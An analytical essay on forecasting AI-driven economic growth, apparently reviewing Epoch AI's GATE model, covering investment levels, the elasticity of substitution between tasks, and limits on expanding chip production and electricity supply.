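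In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach milestones, used revenue to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. So far, the leading AI developer's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this trend, guess how much revenue the leading developer will have when it reaches an automated coder, and work back from that revenue to the effective compute required.

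The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which on this trend means revenue grows tenfold every year. Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast for several years. The forecasters expect a slowdown soon, and their central estimate is that revenue will grow five to seven times a year. Growth has to slow at some point, because in under four years a company with $50 billion of revenue that grew sixfold every year would take in more than all the world's workers earn.

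In this method, the forecasters use revenue only as a gauge of what AI can do. They project the supply of compute separately and don't model anyone spending the revenue. They acknowledge that the gauge is imperfect, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute companies use to serve customers.

The forecasters get similar dates when they replace revenue with the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, or with how much AI speeds up engineers' work. One of them finds this agreement reassuring, but all three methods use the same model of effective compute growth, so they would all be wrong if money for chips ran short. The dates are also for an automated coder, which is a much earlier milestone than full automation.

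### How far apart the two approaches are

The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Not all of this money is for AI, but $0.7 trillion a year is a reasonable starting point. The table shows yearly spending, in trillions of dollars, if it doubles every year and if it doubles every three years, as chip spending does after Davidson's wake-up.

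| Years from the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 2.2 |

Even if spending doubles every year, it takes about five years to reach the level GATE's planner chooses immediately. Total spending before then is about $22 trillion, less than the planner spends in the first year. If spending doubles every three years, it takes more than 15 years to reach the planner's level.

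The add-ons narrow this gap only slightly. They lower the planner's first-year investment from 24% to 15% of output, but investment that doubles every year would make up that difference in only about eight months.

A five-year lag in spending would probably delay full automation by less than five years. Most of the planner's extra spending goes to the adjustment cost, so its lead in chips is much smaller than its lead in spending.

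### Where the money would come from

The planner in GATE can invest up to all of the world's output. By Epoch AI's figures, the world saves about 27% of its output, and replacing worn-out ordinary capital takes almost all of that, about $29 trillion a year. Adding $25 trillion for AI would bring total investment to about half of world output.

People would then have to cut their consumption by about a third, or let factories, roads and houses decay. The planner can impose either immediately, whereas a real company has to persuade lenders and shareholders. Spending that doubles every year would run into the same problem around the fifth year, unless AI had greatly increased output by then.

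Automation could also damage its own funding, because workers save part of their wages and those savings help to pay for investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without this money. In their model, workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of AI each save a fixed share of their income. "Breakaway" occurs when

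savings from capital income + savings from AI income ≥ investment needed to continue automation

The investment on the right covers replacing worn-out machines, adding AI labour, improving AI and automating further tasks.

As an invented example, suppose output is 100 units. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of that, or 6 units. The owners of capital and AI receive 40 and save 40%, or 16 units. Continuing automation costs 20 units, 4 more than the owners save, so it still depends on workers' savings. Now suppose AI takes over more work and 15 units of income move from workers to the owners, while output stays at 100. The owners now save 22 units, enough to pay for automation alone. If the next stage costs 25 units, they again need workers' savings to cover the remaining 3 units, and workers now save only 4.5.

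Edhan and Hellman ask whether each advance in automation produces enough extra saving to pay for the investment it requires. They show that breakaway can become more secure even when the latest advance reduces output, provided enough income moves to the owners of capital and AI. An investor who sees wages falling may also start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

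None of this can happen in GATE, where one representative household receives all income and a fall in wages doesn't reduce the amount available to invest. But the breakaway model assumes that human and AI labour are good substitutes, with ρ between 0 and 1, whereas the tasks in GATE are complements. This assumption probably makes breakaway easier to reach. The paper derives conditions for breakaway but doesn't give a date for it.

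### Rivalry and foresight

Competition between AI companies could push investment either above or below the planner's level. Each company may spend more than is best for the industry because it hopes to be first, and much of the money may pay for duplicated work. A company with few rivals may instead hold back a new system to protect the profits of an old one. If AI labour becomes cheap, most of the $50 trillion would go to customers as lower prices, and investors who expected this would spend less than the planner. In principle, GATE could therefore overestimate or underestimate investment, but real spending is so far below the planner's that the forces holding it back are clearly stronger for now.

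Models in which spending follows a rule have the opposite flaw, because they ignore that investors look ahead. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. These companies are therefore already investing based on future profits, which are left out of a rule that sets spending by a fixed growth rate or last year's revenue.

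Wachter and Wachter start with the growth in investment forecast through 2027 and work out how large a productivity boom would justify it. This reverses the planner's problem, which assumes what AI will achieve and calculates how much people should invest. Their method uses the judgement of people with their own money at stake, but if those people are too optimistic, the inferred boom will be too large as well.

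## How far do tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth?

Anyone who pays for AI has to judge what it will be worth while it can do only some tasks. If AI did half of all tasks and people did the other half, output might rise a lot or barely at all, depending on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Economists call this problem the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now makes many times as much. As factory goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity hardly changes, and the growth of the whole economy depends increasingly on that work.

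In GATE, the effect comes from the formula for effective labour. Suppose there is one human worker per task on average. AI then takes over 30% of tasks, with ten digital workers on each, and the humans move to the other tasks. There are now three digital workers for every person, but with the default ρ of −0.65, the automated tasks make up only 11% of the value of all labour. With a hundred digital workers on each automated task, there are thirty for every person, but the share falls below 3%, because so much of this work is already being done that a little more is worth almost nothing.

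### The limit on partial automation

Even an unlimited supply of digital workers leaves total labour finite until AI can do every task. The limit follows from GATE's formula in four steps, starting from one worker per task and total labour of 1:

1. AI does a share f of tasks without limit. Because ρ is negative, a huge number of workers raised to the power ρ is practically zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum.
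2. The humans spread over the remaining tasks, which gives each task 1/(1 − f) workers.
3. The sum is now (1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ, or (1 − f)^(1 − ρ).
4. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives total labour.

limit if people move = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

If people stay in their old tasks, each remaining task keeps its single worker:

limit if people stay = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

Labour has an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's production function, so with capital fixed, output is multiplied by either limit raised to the power 0.65. The table gives labour and output as multiples of their levels before automation.

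| Tasks automated | ρ | Labour if people move | Output if people move | Labour if people stay | Output if people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.65 | 2.47 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| 30% | −5 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 90% | −0.65 | 346 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 90% | −5 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 1.58 | 1.35 |

In the last row, AI does nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts. If nobody changes jobs, output still rises by only 35%.

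It doesn't take many digital workers to get close to these limits. With 30% of tasks automated and people free to move between tasks, ten digital workers per automated task bring total labour to 84% of its limit when ρ is −0.65, and to practically all of it when ρ is −5. After that, more chips help mainly by allowing AI to do new tasks.

To explain ρ, the appendix to *GATE* gives an example in which ρ is −0.5 and labour becomes unlimited on a third of tasks. It says "total output" rises by a factor of 2.25, but that is the increase in the combined labour input when people stay on their current tasks. Output would rise by a factor of about 1.7, or 2.2 if people moved to the tasks where labour is still limited.

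### Why growth is still so fast in GATE

Potlogea and Ho found that, with GATE's default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, required automating 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining tasks to hold growth back more, and concluded that such constraints, known as Baumol effects, are overrated.

With the R&D wedge, investor uncertainty and the rule that people can't change tasks all turned on, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth became explosive around full automation. These add-ons left ρ at −0.65.

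Epoch AI treats its two rules for labour as opposite extremes. If workers can move freely between tasks, the bottleneck is relatively weak. Epoch AI calls the other rule, under which nobody can move, extremely conservative. Real workers retrain slowly and imperfectly, so actual labour mobility falls between the two.

Growth in GATE can be high even with a strong bottleneck, because the bottleneck limits the level of output, while growth depends on how fast automation raises that limit. Raising the share of tasks automated from GATE's initial 10% to 30% takes about 1.3 orders of magnitude of extra capability, or 2.6 years if training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The next table shows how fast the limit on output would rise during those years if capital stayed fixed.

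| | People move | People stay |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.65 | 17% a year | 10% a year |
| ρ = −5 | 8% a year | 1% a year |

The planner spends enough to automate faster than this, and builds factories as well, so growth above 20% is not surprising. Even at a ρ of −5, the strictest value that GATE allows, growth is still several times its usual rate if workers can move between tasks. It falls to normal only when ρ is very low and workers cannot move. The result therefore reflects Baumol effects less than it reflects GATE's assumption that each tenfold increase in capability automates another 15% of tasks.

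Potlogea and Ho don't take the speed literally either. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

### Where the figure of −0.65 comes from

Epoch AI based its default on *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a survey of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It found no agreement on the value, mainly because researchers model technological change in different ways.

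Epoch AI cites a range from this survey of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole. It converted both ends to ρ, which gives −1.22 and −0.15, and chose a value close to the exact midpoint of −0.69. If AI did 30% of tasks without limit and people moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 1.5 times at the lower end of the range and 6 times at the upper end.

These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, but GATE requires a measure of how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain the difference in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do, and also automate more of the tasks that people do. An estimate for capital and labour includes both responses, but the elasticity between tasks excludes the second. The published estimates are therefore upper limits on the elasticity GATE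 requires, and −0.65 probably makes tasks too easy to substitute.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of −2.33. They take it from a second survey, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, which covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average published estimate was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two methodological problems. By Jones and Tonetti's own argument, 0.3 is also an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. With 0.3 in GATE's formula, automating 30% of tasks would raise output at most 1.4 times, instead of 1.8.

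GATE also uses the estimates inconsistently. It applies estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to the tasks within labour, but then combines labour with capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, where that elasticity is one. If capital and labour were harder to substitute for each other, as the surveys suggest, a shortage of buildings and machines would also limit what digital workers could add.

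Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper. This supports a negative ρ but isn't enough to estimate its size, because the share also depends on how many new tasks computers took over.

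### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". They used American data to estimate how much automation contributed to growth and extended the pattern into the future.

No statistics existed on how many tasks machines had taken over, so the estimates came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. About 1.7% of the remaining human tasks became automated each year. These shares include work such as threshing that machines took over long ago, so they can't be compared with GATE's starting value of 10%.

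Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) would have been lost. Most of that growth came from using machines on more tasks, which removed one bottleneck after another.

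The same accounting can test GATE's elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.3, productivity on human tasks, together with all other sources of progress, would have fallen by about 0.1% a year, and at 0.5 by 0.9% a year. GATE's default corresponds to 0.61, which would mean a fall of nearly 2% a year for seven decades. It is hard to believe that people got worse at their work that quickly, so either GATE's elasticity or ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is too high. Halving the rate of automation would remove the conflict. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and it is the least secure part of their work.

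In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve both machines and people, but machines improve faster. When machines become cheap enough, they take over more tasks, including research tasks. Research and investment each receive a fixed share of output. In one scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in private business. In another, they improve as fast as in the computer industry.

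| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth at first | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the slower scenario, people are only 13% richer in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the faster scenario, the equations give infinite income before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income here means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.

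The numbers are preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) presents a later run in which growth in the faster scenario reaches 13%.

### The last few tasks

The contrast with GATE comes largely from how automation ends. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues can remain limited even when automation is nearly complete. The limit derived above, written with the elasticity σ in place of ρ, is (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks is automated every year, this limit rises by x/(1 − σ) a year, however few tasks are left. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it rises by 2.4% a year, a steady and ordinary rate of growth.

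At this constant rate, going from 90% to 99% automation would take about 135 years, though the rate rises over time in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. In GATE, the last tasks limit growth just as severely but only briefly, because going from 90% to 100% requires only two thirds of an order of magnitude more capability. That takes about 16 months if training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

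Little evidence supports either treatment of the last tasks. Epoch AI drew a straight line because it was simple, and Jones and Tonetti extended a trend from a period in which no technology could learn a wide range of tasks. The remaining tasks may also share a feature, such as needing hands, that makes it either hard or easy to automate them together.

In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho responded to the general argument about bottlenecks by arguing that AI labour can accumulate in a way that human labour can't, and that GATE still produced large accelerations after they had added several bottlenecks. They also worried that adding more would mean forcing the model to give a result they wanted. Their response is a good one to anyone who thinks explosive growth is impossible, but it is weaker against Jones and Tonetti, who agree that growth could explode and disagree about how soon.

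Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier version of their paper. In their model, a new idea improves productivity on all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with AI investment, which GATE already has, and allowing for the possibility that AI might make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Each change would probably speed up growth, but Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

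Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes the speed of automation. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, as the blogger expects, the scarce inputs will be ones such as energy instead of human labour, and the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks will stop mattering. Growth could then reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The conclusion follows if the robots arrive on time, so most of the disagreement is about robotics.

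### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in 2024 with a simpler method based on Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, when a task becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of total costs.

Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks. Other research suggested that just under a quarter of these would be worth automating within ten years, or about 5% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at about 14%, based on experiments with workers using early AI tools. Multiplying 5% by 14% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year,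 roughly ten times as much.

The elasticity between tasks hardly affects Acemoglu's result. Even if AI did unlimited amounts of the 5% of tasks he expects it to do, output would rise by about 2% with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and 8% with GATE's, assuming people stayed in their jobs. His figure is low because he expects AI to do few tasks and to save only a little on each. Hulten's theorem is reliable for such small changes, but not when AI takes over a large part of the economy.

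Jones and Tonetti calculated what would happen if AI did, in unlimited amounts, all the work that accounts for a third of American output, roughly half of what people are paid for. They assumed that displaced workers wouldn't move to other tasks, and found that output would rise by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. If those workers doubled the labour on the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, output would rise by nearly half. With GATE's elasticity, it would rise by 87% even if no workers moved.

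Potlogea and Ho mainly criticise sceptics such as Acemoglu for overconfidence. They added the engineering of AI to a standard economic model and found large accelerations more often than not, so they don't see how anyone can be sure that growth will stay normal. But Acemoglu based his set of tasks on existing technology and looked only ten years ahead. His estimate could be right for that decade and still give no information about full automation, because his method includes no process by which AI learns to do more tasks.

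### How the elasticity changes the date

The elasticity affects the date of full automation partly through the money available to reinvest. The invented economy from the first section, which starts with 20% of tasks automated and always spends 2% of output on AI, can show how much. With initial output set to 100 in every case, full automation takes this long:

| | People move | People stay |
|---|---|---|
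| ρ = −0.65 | 24 years | 28 years |
| ρ = −5 | 26 years | 37 years |

Full automation would take 40 years without growth in spending. If workers can move between tasks, changing ρ from −0.65 to −5 delays full automation by only two years, because each wave of automation still shifts workers to the tasks that need them. If they can't move, the same change causes a nine-year delay, and reinvestment barely speeds up automation.

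Jones and Tonetti describe the strength of this feedback with a single number, Φ. It applies to the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at a constant rate, and if it is above one, growth explodes. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement on human tasks + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ economic growth

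The scenario based on private business assumes 0.5% improvement on human tasks, 1.7% automation and 3% growth, with an elasticity of 0.3. This puts Φ just under one. With GATE's elasticity and everything else the same, Φ would be about 1.6. An uncertain estimate of how tasks substitute for one another can therefore determine whether a continuation of past automation ever leads to explosive growth.

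The elasticity also affects how much people want to invest, an effect that Jones and Tonetti's simulations and the invented economy both leave out. In GATE, with capital fixed and workers free to move between tasks, going from 10% to 30% automation can raise output by 51% when ρ is −0.65 but by only 22% when it is −5. The gain from full automation barely depends on ρ, because a digital workforce as large as the human one, spread evenly over all tasks, doubles total labour whatever the elasticity.

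A lower elasticity therefore delays much of the reward until automation is nearly complete. GATE's planner takes these later gains into account, but at a required return of 7.9% a year, a gain ten years away is worth less than half as much as the same gain today. A company that has to pay for chips out of current revenue would be affected more, because partial automation might never earn enough to pay for the rest.

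Slower growth also lowers the return the planner requires. This offsets some of the lost incentive but doesn't replace the output that early automation would have added to the budget.

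## How quickly can chip production expand?

A larger AI budget brings full automation closer only if it buys more chips, and existing factories couldn't make ten times as many next year. Modellers can represent this limit as a delay between order and delivery, a maximum growth rate, or, as in GATE, a cost that rises with the speed of expansion.

### What has to expand

An AI chip has three main components. Logic dies do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory stores data and feeds it to the logic dies, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that very few companies supply these components. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The finished chips need a data centre and electricity.

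Making a chip in an existing factory takes months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. Building a new chip factory, or fab, takes years. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) looked at 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, with regional averages from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia.

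These figures leave out permits and planning, which bring the usual total to between two and four years. They also leave out extensions to existing fabs, which are a common way for the leading companies to grow and probably a faster one. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that building one takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. American builders don't work around the clock, and according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab.

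The building is only 20% to 40% of a new fab's cost. Much of the rest goes on equipment, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced kind, made by the Dutch company ASML, ships in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *GATE* cites these machines as one reason chip supply is hard to expand, but gives no separate lead time for them.

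Packaging has expanded faster. At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, the method that most leading AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates that this rose to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in the first year and 1.9 in the second.

### GATE's price for speed

In GATE, the cost of a year's chips depends on how much they enlarge the existing stock. Let x be the computing power added during the year, divided by the computing power already installed. With the default exponent of 4 and timescale of 2 years,

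average cost ÷ list price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

Chips bought in small quantities cost the list price, which starts at one dollar for 10^18 operations a year. The last chip of the year costs (1 + 2x)^3 times the list price.

| Added in the year, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after 30% wear | Average cost, as a multiple of list price | Cost of the last chip, as a multiple of list price |
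|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | +20% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 | 27 |
| 130% | +100% | 16 | 47 |

Doubling the stock of chips in a year costs 16 times the list price, because the year's purchases also have to replace the 30% that wears out. Extra spending soon adds very little speed. If the planner raised first-year chip spending fiftyfold, from $200 billion to $10 trillion, additions would only about triple, from 128% of the starting stock to 423%.

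The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's data on fabs, which Epoch AI summarises as taking 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. Epoch AI treats the reciprocal, 50% a year, as the pace at which adjustment costs become significant. But we can't infer from the construction time of one fab how much more it costs to build ten at once. If companies started ten fabs on the same day, all ten might open two years later.

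The exponent has even less evidence behind it. Epoch AI used an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumed that chips are much harder to expand. It allows exponents from 3 to 5 and timescales from 1 to 4 years. Across those ranges, adding 100% of the stock in a year costs from 2.3 to 156 times the list price.

*GATE* also misdescribes its own formula. To explain the timescale, it uses a simpler case, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, and says that spending as much as the existing stock is worth would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The paper's equation gives a loss of about 27%, with the other 73% becoming new capital, so the explanation probably confuses the share lost with the share kept. With the default settings for chips, the same spending would lose 63%.

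A deeper problem is that GATE models a stock of chips but no stock of fabs. A fab that made a million chips last year can make another million this year without new construction. But in the model, an industry that only replaces worn-out chips still pays 2.3 times the list price, even if it hasn't grown for decades. The extra cost would make more sense if it depended on how fast yearly production was growing.

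Better chip designs cause a similar difficulty, because x measures computing power, not the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. GATE's formula makes growth from better designs as expensive as growth from more chips, although better designs don't require producing more chips.

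The 30% rate of wear may also be too high. It is based on Titan processors, some of which failed much earlier than expected, and their 2017 replacements often lasted more than three years. The rate matters little while the stock of chips grows fast, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. But if the stock grew by only 10% a year, a 30% rate of wear would mean that three quarters of new chips were replacements.

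### What the chip boom actually cost

The real chip stock has grown faster than in any row of the table. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips had multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. It later estimated that the total had multiplied by 2.6 over the latest year. Even if no chips wore out, that growth required adding 160% of the starting stock in a year. By GATE's formula, the added chips would cost 24 times their list price, or about 9 times if growth is calculated continuously instead of in yearly steps.

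An H100 would then have cost several hundred thousand dollars, whereas Epoch AI's sales estimates put its price at $25,000. GATE bases its list price on what companies paid for H100s during the boom, so the formula would count any scarcity premium in that price twice. This undermines one possible defence of the formula, which is that companies were already paying a large premium for scarce chips and an H100 would otherwise have cost only a few thousand dollars.

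The cost of components per unit of computing power didn't rise steeply in 2025 either. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, or 2.4 times as much. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so this cost stayed nearly level. At GATE's initial rate of hardware progress, it would have fallen by about a fifth, so shortages may have cancelled out a year of progress. The comparison is rough, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same chips and component costs are not selling prices.

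By 2026 the strain on chip supply was easier to see. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* describes rising memory prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis found computing power scarce in March despite years of construction. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, say that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more computing power. When customers like Anthropic can't get more chips by paying more, supply is closer to fixed than GATE's smooth cost curve implies.

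GATE's defaults still give a fairly realistic growth rate at realistic levels of spending, but only because they treat existing and new chips inconsistently. Epoch AI reduced existing estimates of the chip stock tenfold, because developers can't use every chip for training AI, but didn't make the same reduction for newly bought chips. The resulting starting stock is 10^28 operations a year, worth just $10 billion at the list price, and the formula implies that $200 billion of chip spending would double it in a year.

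Epoch AI, which built GATE, later estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of more than six million H100s by the end of 2024, worth about $200 billion at GATE's list price. If GATE started with this stock, spending $200 billion in a year would add 37% to it, and the stock would grow by only 7% after depreciation. GATE's adjustment cost is therefore far too steep for the chip industry of 2025, but the model's small starting stock hides this problem.

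### Taking over other customers' capacity

Expanding AI chip production may have been cheap partly because AI companies could use factories that already existed. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of those products, which takes much less time than building a factory.

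AI takes up 12% of the production of these wafers, so its use could grow about eightfold before none were left for other customers. If it doubled every year, this would take about three years. Computing power could keep growing for longer, because each new generation of chips gets more computation from each wafer.

The same shift happened on a smaller scale in memory. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, when new American export controls cut off most of its supply. American designers then bought much more, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the world. Memory makers were also expanding, and sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

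Taking over existing capacity explains less of the growth in packaging. The four designers were already using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2024, so most of the later growth had to come from new production lines. AI companies therefore had two advantages during the boom: they could take over existing logic capacity, and the parts of the supply chain that did need to be built were small enough to double in a year.

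Both advantages are shrinking. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that AI will use just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which also includes older processes, and they rise partly because AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process. But once AI uses 86% of a process's output, taking the rest would increase its supply by only 16%.

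After that, AI chip production can't grow much faster than fab capacity, except through better designs. TSMC can't expand quickly by investing a few billion more, because it first has to build and equip new cleanrooms. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years, about as long as it takes to build a new fab. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry expected to start building 18 fabs in 2025, most of which would begin operating in 2026 or 2027. Those include fabs for many other kinds of chips, so the total doesn't show how much capacity AI will gain.

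Memory is also likely to remain in short supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and says all three suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Such funding should increase supply later, but the lines take time to build.

The loss of spare capacity could slow progress considerably. If growth in the chip stock fell from 2.5 times a year to 1.5 times, chips would add 0.18 orders of magnitude of compute a year instead of 0.40. Training runs could grow faster than the stock for a while if AI developers used a larger share of it. But speeding up the whole build-out would require "dramatic economic changes", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, because capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

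### Electricity

More chips are of little use without the power to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips sold by then were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts, compared with 400 for its predecessor, the A100, but has a little over three times the computing power, so it uses about 45% less power per operation. Efficiency gains on this scale don't cancel out growth in the chip stock, though. If computing power grew 2.6 times in a year and the added chips used half as much power per operation as the old ones, total power use would still rise by 80%.

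GATE does not limit how fast electricity supply can grow, and its list price covers the chip but not the cooling or the power connection. *GATE* names electricity, advanced chip manufacturing and infrastructure as constraints that its adjustment cost may not fully capture. It says that modelling them directly could substantially change how soon and how widely people use AI.

Companies have so far found enough power for very large data centres, and the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months. This doesn't show how fast total capacity can grow, because a company can choose the best location for one huge data centre, but the industry eventually has to use worse locations.

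### Cost, delay or cap

A smooth adjustment cost and a fixed construction delay can give different dates even when their average lag is the same. Suppose demand for chip capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If every order takes exactly two years to fill, capacity equals the demand of two years earlier, and any milestone that depends on capacity comes two years late.

Now suppose suppliers fill part of each order immediately and the rest gradually, with an average wait of two years. A smooth adjustment cost has a similar effect, because it makes companies spread an expansion over time. If g is the continuous growth rate of demand (0.92 in this example),

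capacity = demand ÷ (1 + 2g)

delay to a milestone = ln(1 + 2g) ÷ g = 1.1 years

The milestone now comes only 1.1 years late. In a fast-growing industry most orders are recent, so the share of these that arrives early outweighs the older orders that arrive late. At 10% growth a year, the two delays would differ by only about two months. A smooth cost matched to the average lag in a slow-growing industry will therefore give dates that are too early for a boom.

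A planner who knows what AI will be worth can order fabs years in advance, so a fixed delay slows expansion only in the first few years. A smooth cost makes fast growth more expensive for as long as that growth continues, however early the planner starts. Unlike a cap, neither the delay nor the cost sets a firm limit on growth.

The next table compares the smooth cost, the delay and the cap for a planner who starts with GATE's initial stock of chips and spends $10 trillion a year on more. List prices stay constant. The smooth cost is the one used in GATE. With the delay, chips cost the list price but arrive two years after the order, and none are on order at the start. The cap limits the stock's growth to a factor of 2.5 a year.

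| End of year | Stock with smooth cost | Stock with two-year delay | Stock with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 4 | 87 | 1,700 | 39 |
| 5 | 152 | 2,190 | 98 |

If the next stage of automation needs ten times as many chips, it becomes possible in the second year under the smooth cost, sooner than under the delay. If it needs a hundred times as many, the order reverses, and it becomes possible first under the delay, in the third year. The thousandfold jump is unrealistic because nobody could find the engineers and equipment to build that many fabs at once. A realistic model would need both a delay for each fab and a limit on how many companies can build at the same time.

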